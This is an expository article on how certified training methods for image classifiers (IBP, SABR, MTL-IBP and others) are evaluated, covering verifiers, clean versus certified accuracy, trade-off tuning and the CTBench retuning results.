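# Metrics beyond certified accuracy for evaluating certified training methods

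## What certified training produces and how its results are reported

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a separate program, the verifier, can later prove that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. The field grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a network get them wrong. Early defences trained networks against particular attacks, and stronger attacks often broke them. A proof covers every change up to a stated size, so it holds against any attack that stays within that size.

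Papers usually rank certified training methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class under every allowed perturbation. This figure depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the training method, and the ranking can change under other measures.

### The training problem

The stated size is the perturbation radius, ε. An altered image lies within the radius if no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, so ε = 2/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most two steps on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file. The change is small, but it can affect every value at once. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and if each can take five levels, the number of possible altered images has more than 2,000 digits, which is too many to check one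 by one.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make its average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network f gives less probability to the correct label y. In 2018 Madry and colleagues proposed minimising the worst loss within the radius instead, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still start from that min-max problem:

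choose θ to minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x

Computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Training methods therefore estimate it from below or from above.

An attack gives an estimate from below. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within the radius, takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back inside the radius whenever a step leaves it. A verifier gives an estimate from above. For each wrong class it computes a lower limit on the margin, meaning the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one, and the limit holds for every image within the radius. If all these limits are positive, the verifier has its proof. De Palma (2026),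 in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets the two estimates on either side of the quantity that training is after:

loss at the attack's image ≤ worst loss within the radius ≤ loss computed from the verifier's limits

The left inequality holds because the attack's image is one of the permitted images, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum. The right one holds because the verifier's limits lie at or below the true margins, and smaller margins mean a larger loss.

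PGD attacks can miss adversarial examples in practice, so accuracy under attack can overstate true robust accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points, at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search then found an altered image within the same radius that the network classified as a "two".

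Adversarial training minimises the left-hand loss. It produces networks that resist attacks well, but verifiers can prove little about them in reasonable time. Certified training in its original form minimises the right-hand loss, and De Palma describes the resulting networks as easy to verify but less accurate on ordinary images. The more successful recent methods mix the two losses.

### Interval bound propagation

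Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the right-hand side with the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper bound for every value through the network layer by layer, which Gowal and colleagues estimate takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. A layer that computes Wz + b turns an interval with centre μ and half-width r into one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval.

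Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a software library and benchmark for certified training, work the method through on a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]:

- The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].
- The ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2].
- The output lies in 2 − [0, 2] = [0, 2].

So three lines of arithmetic prove that y is never negative, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs. The bounds are also exact here, because y equals 0 when both inputs are 1, and it equals 2 whenever their sum is negative.

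The IBP bounds become loose if x₁ is added to the network's output, so that y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + x₁. IBP now computes [0, 2] + [−1, 1] = [−1, 3] and can no longer rule out a negative output, although the true range is [1, 3]. To reach the lower bound of −1, x₁ would have to be 1 to maximize the ReLU and −1 to minimize the added term. IBP treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) gives this as the general cause of loose interval bounds, and adds that the excess grows as loose bounds pass through further layers.

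How loose IBP is depends heavily on the network, and training can change it. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on IBP bounds, then computed two upper limits on the error rate within the radius, one from IBP alone and one from a near-exact solver that needs far more computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the limits were 68.44% and 67.96% at ε = 8/255, and 55.88% and 49.98% at ε = 2/255. Training had made IBP almost as tight as the solver at the larger radius, but less so at the smaller one.

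### Incomplete and complete verifiers

IBP is an incomplete verifier. It is fast, but its bounds are loose, so it may fail to prove that a robust prediction is robust. Its failure on the modified toy network therefore does not show whether y can be negative. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier would determine whether each prediction is robust. Complete verifiers usually use branch and bound. They compute fast bounds first, and if these are inconclusive, they split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, splitting again as needed.

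In a ReLU network, the natural place to split is an unstable neuron, which is a ReLU that is on for some inputs within the radius and off for others. The toy network's only ReLU is unstable because x₁ + x₂ can be negative or positive.

The proof succeeds if we split on the unstable neuron. If the neuron is off, the modified network computes y = 2 + x₁, which lies in [1, 3]. If it is on, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, x₁ cancels, and y = 2 − x₂, which also lies in [1, 3]. Either way, y is positive. With n unstable neurons there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases, so in practice a complete verifier always runs with a time limit.

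Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver 10 minutes per image, tried a simpler relaxation if time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. Their certified figures can therefore be too low but not too high. Mao and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 seconds per image in their main experiments, as did Kaulen and colleagues.

In some settings, verifiers used to run out of time on a negligible number of images. For one small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues counted between 3 and 58 undecided images out of 10,000, depending on the radius. Verifiers leave many more images undecided for larger networks on harder data. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for six networks produced by current certified training. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN,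 combines fast bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. With 1,000 seconds per image, it left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided.

Undecided images can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust, as happens with two of those six networks. Both classify CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, and one is a wider version of the other. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided, and the wide one has 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network could still be more robust, because if every undecided image were robust, the standard network would reach 72.62% and the wide one 74.61%. The wide network also classifies more unmodified images correctly, 85.37% against 83.54%.

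### Clean, adversarial and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy (also called natural or standard accuracy) is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a specified attack perturbs them within the radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the network correctly classifies every input within the radius.

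Between the last two lies a quantity that nobody measures directly, the true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs for which no altered input within the radius changes the answer from the correct one, whether or not anyone can prove it. The four always come in the same order:

certified ≤ true robust ≤ adversarial ≤ clean

An input with a valid proof is robust, so it survives any attack within the radius. An input that survives an attack must also be classified correctly when unmodified, because the unmodified input lies within the radius and misclassifying it already counts as a failure.

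This ordering assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so near a decision boundary one program may prove a prediction robust while another finds an apparent counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the altered input to lie exactly within the permitted range. If the network's output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof.

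Take a test set of ten images, one of which the verifier fails to decide:

| Images | Unmodified | After the attack | Verifier at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | correct | correct | proved robust |
| 7 | correct | correct | undecided |
| 8 and 9 | correct | wrong | not robust |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | not robust |

Clean accuracy is 90%, adversarial accuracy 70% and certified accuracy 60%. The certifiability gap is adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy, which here is 10 percentage points. The gap is entirely due to image 7, which the attack has not broken and the verifier has not proved safe. True robust accuracy is therefore either 60% or 70%. More computing time might produce a proof, which would mean certified accuracy understated robust accuracy, or a counterexample, which would mean the attack was too weak.

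In practice, the gap between certified and adversarial accuracy ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole of adversarial accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD attacks at 2/255 and measured an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%. Their complete verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, so they reported the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero. Its true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 72%, so the low certified accuracy does not show that the network is fragile.

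Adversarial accuracy also has a weakness, because it depends on the attack used. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack, a strong set of standard attacks, on adversarially trained networks. For networks from certified training, they combined PGD with a branch-and-bound search for counterexamples, which they found slightly stronger than AutoAttack on those networks.

### The methods and settings that recur

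Seven training methods appear again and again in this literature:

- PGD adversarial training minimises the loss on altered images that a PGD attack finds.
- IBP minimises a worst-case loss that it computes from interval bounds over the whole radius.
- CROWN-IBP takes interval bounds for the inner layers and tighter linear bounds for the output.
- SABR applies IBP to a small box around an image that an attack has found.
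- TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and PGD to the rest.
- STAPS is TAPS on SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the PGD loss and the IBP loss.

PGD adversarial training is a reference point because it gives good accuracy under attack, but a verifier can prove its networks robust on almost no inputs. The other six methods all produce networks that a verifier can prove robust on some inputs.

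The test settings are also standard. Papers use MNIST with ε = 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 with 2/255 and 8/255, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 colour images in 200 classes, with 1/255. The MNIST radii are much larger than the others, with 0.3 equal to more than 76 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, but the digits are close to pure black and white and stay legible after such changes. Nearly all papers use the same network, CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with more than 10 million parameters in the version of Mao and colleagues. It is small by current standards, in large part because verification takes so much computation.

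### The usual results table

A typical paper reports one clean accuracy and one certified accuracy for each method in each setting. The method with the highest certified accuracy counts as the state of the art. Certified accuracy also depends on the choice of verifier, which Mao and colleagues showed by certifying the same six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with IBP, with CROWN-IBP's bounds, and with the complete verifier MN-BaB.

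| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified by IBP (%) | Certified by CROWN-IBP (%) | Certified by MN-BaB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

The usual table would report only the clean and MN-BaB columns, and MTL-IBP would come first. When IBP is the verifier, MTL-IBP comes last, with proofs for fewer than 1% of images, and the IBP-trained network comes first. The networks are the same in all three columns. MTL-IBP's lead is real, but only for someone with enough compute to run a complete verifier, whereas most of the proofs for the IBP-trained network take very little compute.

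The reported clean accuracy also depends on which result researchers chose to report. Most of these methods have a trade-off parameter that shifts weight during training between the certified loss and a clean or adversarial loss, so each method could have produced a series of results. Kaulen and colleagues object that researchers have used different standards to choose among them. Some tuned for certified accuracy alone and others for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, while in most papers researchers did not disclose what they were tuning for.

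Early papers often reported more measures. Gowal and colleagues gave clean, adversarial and certified error rates side by side, and their experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255, shows why the additional results are useful. Converted to accuracies, their IBP-trained network scored 15.96% clean, 9.12% under a PGD attack and 6.13% certified. An adversarially trained network scored 48.48% clean and 29.97% under attack, with no certified result. Ranking by certified accuracy puts the IBP network first because it is the only one with proofs, even though it correctly classifies about a third as many unmodified images as the other network and less than a third as many under attack.

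Neither network is better in every respect, and a user who needs guarantees may have good reason to accept the loss. But a reader who sees only certified accuracy cannot know about that loss. Ranking methods by certified accuracy alone may also leave out other measures, which could change which method looks best.

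## SABR and MTL-IBP: one setting that moves a method along the trade-off

SABR and MTL-IBP each have a single trade-off parameter between 0 and 1. Both methods reduce to PGD adversarial training at 0 and to IBP at 1. Each value in between produces a different network, so the numbers in a paper's table are one point on a curve of possible results.

### The two losses

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. For each training image x, it works as follows:

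1. Run a PGD attack within the radius ε to find an altered image with a high loss.
2. Set the half-width of a box to τ = λε, where λ is the trade-off parameter.
3. If necessary, move the attack's image to within ε − τ of x, so that a box centred on it stays inside the permitted region.
4. Pass the box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting limits on the margins.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the published λ is 0.1, so each pixel value in the box can move by 0.2 steps in either direction instead of 2. The loss no longer covers every permitted image, so it is not an upper bound on the worst loss. SABR relies on the worst images lying close to the one the attack found. The position of the box matters a great deal. With λ = 0.05, Müller and colleagues certified 61.0% of the first 1,000 test images when the box surrounded the attack's image, and 27.4% when it surrounded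 the unmodified image.

Shrinking the box tightens the bounds more than proportionally. A linear layer multiplies the width of an interval by a fixed factor, so halving the input width halves the output width. But a ReLU turns a narrow interval around a negative number into a single point, because the whole interval lies below zero, while a wide interval around the same number reaches above zero and keeps some of its width. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width grows faster than the input width whenever the ReLU's inputs are more often negative than positive, and they observed that inputs were more often negative in trained networks.

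MTL-IBP leaves the box at full size and mixes two losses instead. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define it as:

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) × loss at the attack's image + α × loss computed from IBP's limits

MTL-IBP uses an α of only 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. This small weight can still matter because the IBP loss can be very large. Suppose the loss on the adversarial image is 0.8 and the IBP loss is 100. The combined loss is then 0.996 × 0.8 + 0.004 × 100 ≈ 1.2, and a third of it comes from IBP.

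MTL-IBP also depends on the attack. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the adversarial loss with the loss on the unmodified image, certified accuracy fell from 63.24% to 36.09%, even though they raised α to make the network easier to verify.

### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues noticed that SABR and MTL-IBP share a property, which they named expressivity. A family of losses with a parameter α is expressive if it meets three conditions:

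- For every α from 0 to 1, the loss lies between the loss at the attack's image and the loss computed from the verifier's limits.
- The loss rises continuously as α grows.
- At α = 0 it equals the loss at the attack's image, and at α = 1 it equals the loss from the verifier's limits.

MTL-IBP meets these conditions because it is a weighted average of the two end values. In SABR, λ serves as α. The box is a single image at λ = 0 and the whole permitted region at λ = 1. Each box contains all the smaller ones, so as λ grows, the limits can only loosen and the loss can only rise.

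They hypothesized that good results come from this property and not from any particular formula. To test this, they built two other expressive losses: CC-IBP, which averages the margins before computing a loss, and Exp-IBP, which averages the logarithms of the two losses. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP reached 80.09% clean and 63.78% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 80.11% and 63.24%, and Exp-IBP 80.61% and 61.65%. The results are fairly close, which supports the hypothesis. The methods used very different values of α (0.01, 0.004 and 0.095, respectively), so the same α does not set the same trade-off in each method. In 2026, De Palma still described expressive losses as the state of the art.

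In practice, researchers have to try several values of α. Earlier work had assumed that a training loss closer to the true worst loss gives a better network, which would suggest choosing the α with the closest match. De Palma and colleagues tested this by estimating the worst loss on 100 held-out images, with 15 seconds of branch and bound for each wrong class. The α with the closest match often did not give the best network, which they defined as the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and estimated worst loss. It was better for the training loss to be above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

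### The shape of the curve

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1. As λ fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose, while certified accuracy under the complete verifier MN-BaB rose at first and then dropped. De Palma and colleagues varied α for their three losses and also found that clean accuracy rose steadily as α fell, while certified accuracy could rise and then fall. Mao and colleagues tested SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255. They report that putting less weight on IBP at first improves both clean and certified accuracy, but past a certain point certified accuracy drops sharply while clean accuracy keeps rising.

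Three of Mao and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show roughly where the curve begins, peaks and ends. The networks also differ in other training settings, so they do not lie on exactly the same curve.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Certified share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (α = 1) | 67.49 | 55.99 | 83% |
| MTL-IBP (α of 0.05 or less) | 78.82 | 64.41 | 82% |
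| PGD (α = 0) | 88.67 | about 0 | about 0 |

The last column shows why certified accuracy peaks at MTL-IBP. Certified accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that the verifier can prove. From IBP to MTL-IBP, clean accuracy rises by 11 points and the provable share barely changes, so certified accuracy rises. From MTL-IBP to PGD, the provable share drops sharply, so certified accuracy falls.

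Unstable neurons account for much of this collapse, because a complete verifier has to split on them. Müller and colleagues used IBP bounds at 2/255 to count unstable neurons, and found 1.18% in an IBP-trained network, 3.67% in a SABR network and 65.5% in a PGD-trained one. MN-BaB could handle the number in the SABR network, about three times that in the IBP-trained network, but not the number in the PGD-trained network, which was more than fifty times as high.

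### Why the peak depends on the verifier

With a verifier that takes little compute, the provable share of correct answers starts to fall much earlier. At 2/255, IBP alone certifies none of the correct answers of De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network, compared with 79% for an IBP-trained network that Müller and colleagues list for comparison. The gain in clean accuracy cannot make up for that. Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied λ. At λ = 1, the choice of verifier made little difference. As λ fell, certified accuracy dropped quickly under IBP. It fell more slowly under DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier with tighter bounds, but did not benefit from the more accurate networks there either. Müller and colleagues suggest that the extra accuracy may depend on interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures.

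A larger α therefore suits weaker verifiers, and also larger radii, where branch and bound is less effective. De Palma and colleagues found that MTL-IBP had the best balance with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, but around 0.5 at 8/255. Their published network at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 63.24% under branch and bound, 51.35% under a faster verifier with linear bounds, and 0.00% under IBP. At 8/255 the figures are 35.44%, 34.64% and 34.64%, so with half the weight on the IBP loss, branch and bound adds less than one percentage point.

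### Rules for choosing the reported point

Mao and colleagues say they maximise certified accuracy, with any improvement in clean accuracy "seen as a bonus". In their validation study, De Palma and colleagues compared trade-offs by the sum of clean and certified accuracy, after choosing α by the sum of the corresponding losses. For their main results, they tuned by hand on the evaluation images, which they say is common in the field. Kaulen and colleagues list Müller and colleagues among the many who did not disclose a tuning rule, and observe that researchers have mostly tuned by hand until they had one network that compared well with the state of the art.

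Each rule gives clean accuracy a different weight relative to certified accuracy. Maximising certified accuracy gives clean accuracy no weight, so any gain in certified accuracy, however small, justifies any loss of clean accuracy. Maximising the sum of the two weights them equally, so an image counts twice if the network classifies it correctly with a proof of robustness, and once if it does so without one.

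Choosing α by certified accuracy alone is a problem near the peak, because certified accuracy is almost flat there while clean accuracy is still changing. When De Palma and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 0.7 for CC-IBP at 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 35.11% to 35.29% and clean accuracy fell from 53.62% to 51.45%. Choosing by certified accuracy alone would therefore give up more than two points of clean accuracy to gain 0.18 points of certified accuracy. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.29 in certified accuracy when they repeated the training at α = 0.5.

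The rule can also decide which method wins. Kaulen and colleagues, who searched over many settings at once, list these four networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, first | 79.87 | 64.54 | 144.41 |
| MTL-IBP, second | 79.95 | 63.99 | 143.94 |
| SABR, first | 80.15 | 64.44 | 144.59 |
| SABR, second | 81.96 | 64.11 | 146.07 |

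If a paper's table reported each method's network with the highest certified accuracy, it would show the first network of each, and MTL-IBP would win by 64.54% to 64.44%. If it reported the network with the highest sum, SABR's second network would replace its first, and SABR would win by 146.07 to 144.41. MTL-IBP's win is less convincing, because its lead is 0.10 points and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant. SABR's second network is 2.09 points ahead in clean accuracy.

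The method that ranks first can also change when only the trade-off parameter changes. De Palma and colleagues certified two CC-IBP networks and two SABR networks at 8/255. A CC-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy, 35.29% against 35.01% for the better SABR network, but a SABR network has the highest sum, 90.70 against 88.73.

### Whether to fix one rule

A single rule for the whole field would give every method one score and stop researchers from picking whichever rule favours their own method. It would also keep the computing time for experiments manageable. Müller and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train a CIFAR-10 network and about 28 hours to verify it, each on a single graphics processor. At that rate, one point on the curve takes 35 hours and a sweep of 20 values takes 700. Kaulen and colleagues used 1,311 hours on complete verification for MTL-IBP in one setting. Few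 research groups have that much computing time for every method they compare against.

The main objection to a single rule is that none suits every user. Someone who needs as many guarantees as possible may need a different method from someone who can accept fewer in exchange for better clean accuracy, and a single score doesn't show this. If the field did settle on one rule, certified accuracy alone would be a poor choice, because near its peak the amount of clean accuracy lost would depend on random variation between runs. Adding clean and certified accuracy avoids this, but weighting them equally is arbitrary.

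A common rule would not make the comparison fair if researchers tuned some methods more carefully than others. On Tiny ImageNet, Müller and colleagues reported 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy for SABR. De Palma and colleagues retuned it, lowering λ from 0.4 to 0.01 and strengthening a penalty on large weights, and obtained 38.68% and 25.85%. Their own MTL-IBP network reached 26.09% certified accuracy, so its lead over SABR on that measure shrank from 5.63 points to 0.24. Both of SABR's accuracies improved, so the original result was well below what the method could achieve, and no rule for weighing the two accuracies would have justified choosing it.

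Publishing a sweep of the trade-off parameter would solve part of the problem, because readers could decide for themselves how to weigh clean accuracy against certified accuracy. The results would still depend on the settings held fixed. Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with 20 values of α between 0.000001 and 1, kept every other setting as De Palma and colleagues had published it, and certified the networks with a fast verifier. At 2/255, their search over all settings found some networks better than those on the one-parameter curve.

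## CTBench: the ranking after every method was retuned

When De Palma and colleagues retuned one competing method, SABR, in one setting, most of their own method's lead disappeared. In CTBench (ICML 2025), Mao and colleagues retuned and retrained six certified training methods in five settings and compared the results with the published ones. They conclude in the abstract that almost all the methods do better than their published results, and that recent methods have a much smaller advantage over older ones than originally claimed. Both conclusions are based on certified accuracy, and clean accuracy does not always support them.

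### Problems with earlier comparisons

Verification takes so much computing time that researchers usually copied the results of older methods from earlier papers. Mao and colleagues object that the copied results came from different verifiers with different time limits. For example, De Palma and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds per image, while De Palma allowed 600 in 2026. A longer limit can raise certified accuracy but cannot lower it, so part of a new method's lead may come from the verifier.

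Switching between two modern complete verifiers barely changes the results. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the verifier that De Palma and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, the two gave different results for only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. The difference between a complete and an incomplete verifier is larger, almost two points even for CTBench's IBP-trained network at 2/255. An old baseline certified with fast bounds could therefore look that much worse than it is.

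Tuning was also unequal. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with the published settings often overfitted, doing much better on training images than on new ones. A common remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds to the loss a small constant times the sum of the absolute weights. When they varied only this constant for IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%. A baseline can easily lose a point or two if nobody tunes it well, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method.

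Finally, published figures were usually the best of three training runs with different random seeds. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Mao and colleagues' three MTL-IBP runs at 2/255 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points in certified accuracy, so reporting the best run would add about 0.3 points, which is more than MTL-IBP's published lead of 0.26 points over STAPS in that setting.

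### The earlier SoK benchmark

A benchmark for certified robustness already existed. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, reviewed the field and tested more than 20 methods for verifying and training robust networks. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security. The final version appeared in 2023.)

For deterministic proofs, the kind CTBench deals with, the tests compared verifiers. Li and colleagues trained seven CIFAR-10 network designs, ranging from 50 to about 200,000 neurons, once with PGD adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP. They ran every verifier on 100 test images at a perturbation radius of 8/255, with 60 seconds per image. For the smallest adversarially trained network, complete verifiers certified 19% of the images and IBP certified none. For the largest CROWN-IBP network, IBP certified 28% and the complete verifiers were too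 slow to certify any.

These experiments cannot rank today's training methods because they include only one certified training method and use 100 test images, so each image counts for one percentage point.

Li and colleagues also compiled a leaderboard of certified accuracies published up to August 2022. Mao and colleagues call the benchmark outdated, giving its best results as 89% on MNIST at 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, whereas recent methods have passed 93% and 62%. But the leaderboard in the final version lists higher figures for deterministic proofs, 93.20% and 60.5%. A better reason to call it outdated is that it omits SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP. Its numbers are also quoted, so each entry depends on the network, tuning and verifier used in its original paper.

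One leaderboard entry, randomized smoothing with 68.2% at 2/255, is higher than any result in CTBench. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Mao and colleagues left it out of CTBench and argue that deterministic methods do better on this type of perturbation. Their evidence is a comparison with one recent smoothing method, which reached at most 51.98% at 2/255. The 68.2% on the leaderboard is evidence against their claim, but Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of method separately because deterministic and probabilistic guarantees differ.

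### One codebase, one network, one verifier

Every network in CTBench's main results is a CNN7. To certify an image, Mao and colleagues try IBP's bounds and CROWN-IBP's bounds, and run MN-BaB only if both fail. They trained every method in the same software, with a loss of the same form:

total loss = (1 − w) × clean loss + w × robust loss + penalties

Each method supplies its own robust loss, and w sets how much weight it gets. Earlier code had to keep w at 1 because of how it handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values in each layer using their mean and spread over the current batch of training images. Mao and colleagues found two faults in existing implementations:

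- **Inconsistent statistics within a training step.** Some code computed the robust loss with averages accumulated over earlier batches and the clean loss with statistics from the current batch. The two losses then belonged to slightly different networks, so it made little sense to add them. CTBench sets the statistics once per batch and uses them for the attack and for both losses.
- **Statistics from partial batches.** If a batch does not fit in memory, a program can process it in parts and add up the gradients. Existing code normalised each part separately, which lost the benefit of the larger batch. CTBench computes the statistics over the full batch first.

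These repairs made w tunable. CTBench reports that values below 1 can improve both clean and certified accuracy by a large margin at small radii. Its tuned values at 2/255 are 0.7 for SABR and 0.9 for MTL-IBP.

CTBench then searched a grid of settings for each method, with up to 250 evaluations, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The grid contained several strengths of the L1 penalty, four values of w and, in some settings, training radii larger than the test radius. For example, the chosen SABR network for 2/255 was trained at 3/255. All methods used the same random seed.

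The search was narrower for the trade-off parameters. For SABR, Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published λ, and raised it in steps of 0.1 when they saw a large certifiability gap. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, they tried α values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, but not De Palma and colleagues' published value of 0.004. Both choices favour networks that are easier to verify over networks with higher clean accuracy.

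Like the earlier papers, CTBench tuned on the same images it used for its reported results. Kaulen and colleagues object that this inflates the figures.

### Repairs or tuning

The improvement comes from both the repaired code and the tuning, and their contributions are hard to separate. On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues describe the gains as comparable to those from new algorithms, "with only implementation changes". In the paper they measured the split once, for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in CTBench's code, 0.08 points higher, and tuning added another 0.62 points to reach 93.80%. They caution that this split is not clean, because the repairs make new settings available and because the published figure was the best of three runs.

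They also compared their code with De Palma and colleagues' on CNN5, a smaller network with five layers, using the settings they had tuned for CNN7 in both. The certified accuracies were:

| Method | De Palma and colleagues' code (%) | CTBench code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 81.81 | 92.88 |
| SABR | 90.87 | 92.62 |
| MTL-IBP | 91.45 | 92.49 |

The methods rank in the opposite order in the two codebases. MTL-IBP beats IBP by almost ten points in the first column, while IBP is slightly ahead in the second. This does not show that IBP is the better method, because the differences in the last column are small. The settings may also suit CTBench's code better, since Mao and colleagues tuned them there. But a paper that took its IBP baseline from the first column would have reported a large improvement that mostly disappears in the second.

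### What remained of the lead over IBP

Mao and colleagues' main example of a shrinking advantage is MNIST at 0.3. They measure the advantage with certified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Among the published results, IBP had 93.10% certified accuracy and the best recent methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, had 93.62%. After retuning, IBP had 93.80% and the best method, TAPS, had 93.95%. The calculation is:

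published: (100 − 93.10) / (100 − 93.62) − 1 = 6.90 / 6.38 − 1 = 8.15%

retuned: (100 − 93.80) / (100 − 93.95) − 1 = 6.20 / 6.05 − 1 = 2.48%

The difference is divided by the better method's error, so the result is how much larger IBP's error is than the best method's. Mao and colleagues call this a relative error reduction, but a reduction would normally be measured from IBP's error, which gives 7.5% and 2.4% and leads to the same conclusion. In absolute terms, the lead fell from 52 to 15 of the 10,000 test images.

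Even the remaining lead is uncertain. When Mao and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, IBP averaged 93.82% certified accuracy and TAPS 93.90%, with standard deviations of about 0.1. On this benchmark, a well-tuned IBP network has practically the same certified accuracy as networks trained with the newer methods.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP kept most of its lead over IBP. It was 10.39 points ahead in the published results (63.24% against 52.85%) and 8.42 points ahead in CTBench (64.41% against 55.99%). MTL-IBP's network in CTBench is at least 8.31 points more robust, however the undecided images would be resolved, because its true robust accuracy is at least 64.41% and IBP's cannot exceed its adversarial accuracy of 56.10%. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is also 11.33 points higher.

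At 8/255, certified accuracy and clean accuracy lead to different conclusions:

| | IBP (%) | MTL-IBP (%) | Lead of MTL-IBP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, published | 34.97 | 35.44 | 0.47 |
| Certified accuracy, CTBench | 35.28 | 35.41 | 0.13 |
| Clean accuracy, published | 48.94 | 53.35 | 4.41 |
| Clean accuracy, CTBench | 48.51 | 54.28 | 5.77 |

IBP and MTL-IBP are effectively tied on certified accuracy, because the 0.13-point gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation over three seeds (0.28 for IBP and 0.18 for MTL-IBP). The order of the other methods is just as unreliable. STAPS is fifth of six in the main results, with 35.11%, but has the highest average over three seeds, 35.32%.

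MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 5.77 points higher, or 577 more of the 10,000 test images classified correctly, and its lead averaged over the three seeds is 4.98 points. Retuning therefore shrank MTL-IBP's advantage in certified accuracy but increased it in clean accuracy. A user would have little reason to choose the IBP network over the MTL-IBP one, except that it takes less compute to train.

### Whether the methods beat their published results

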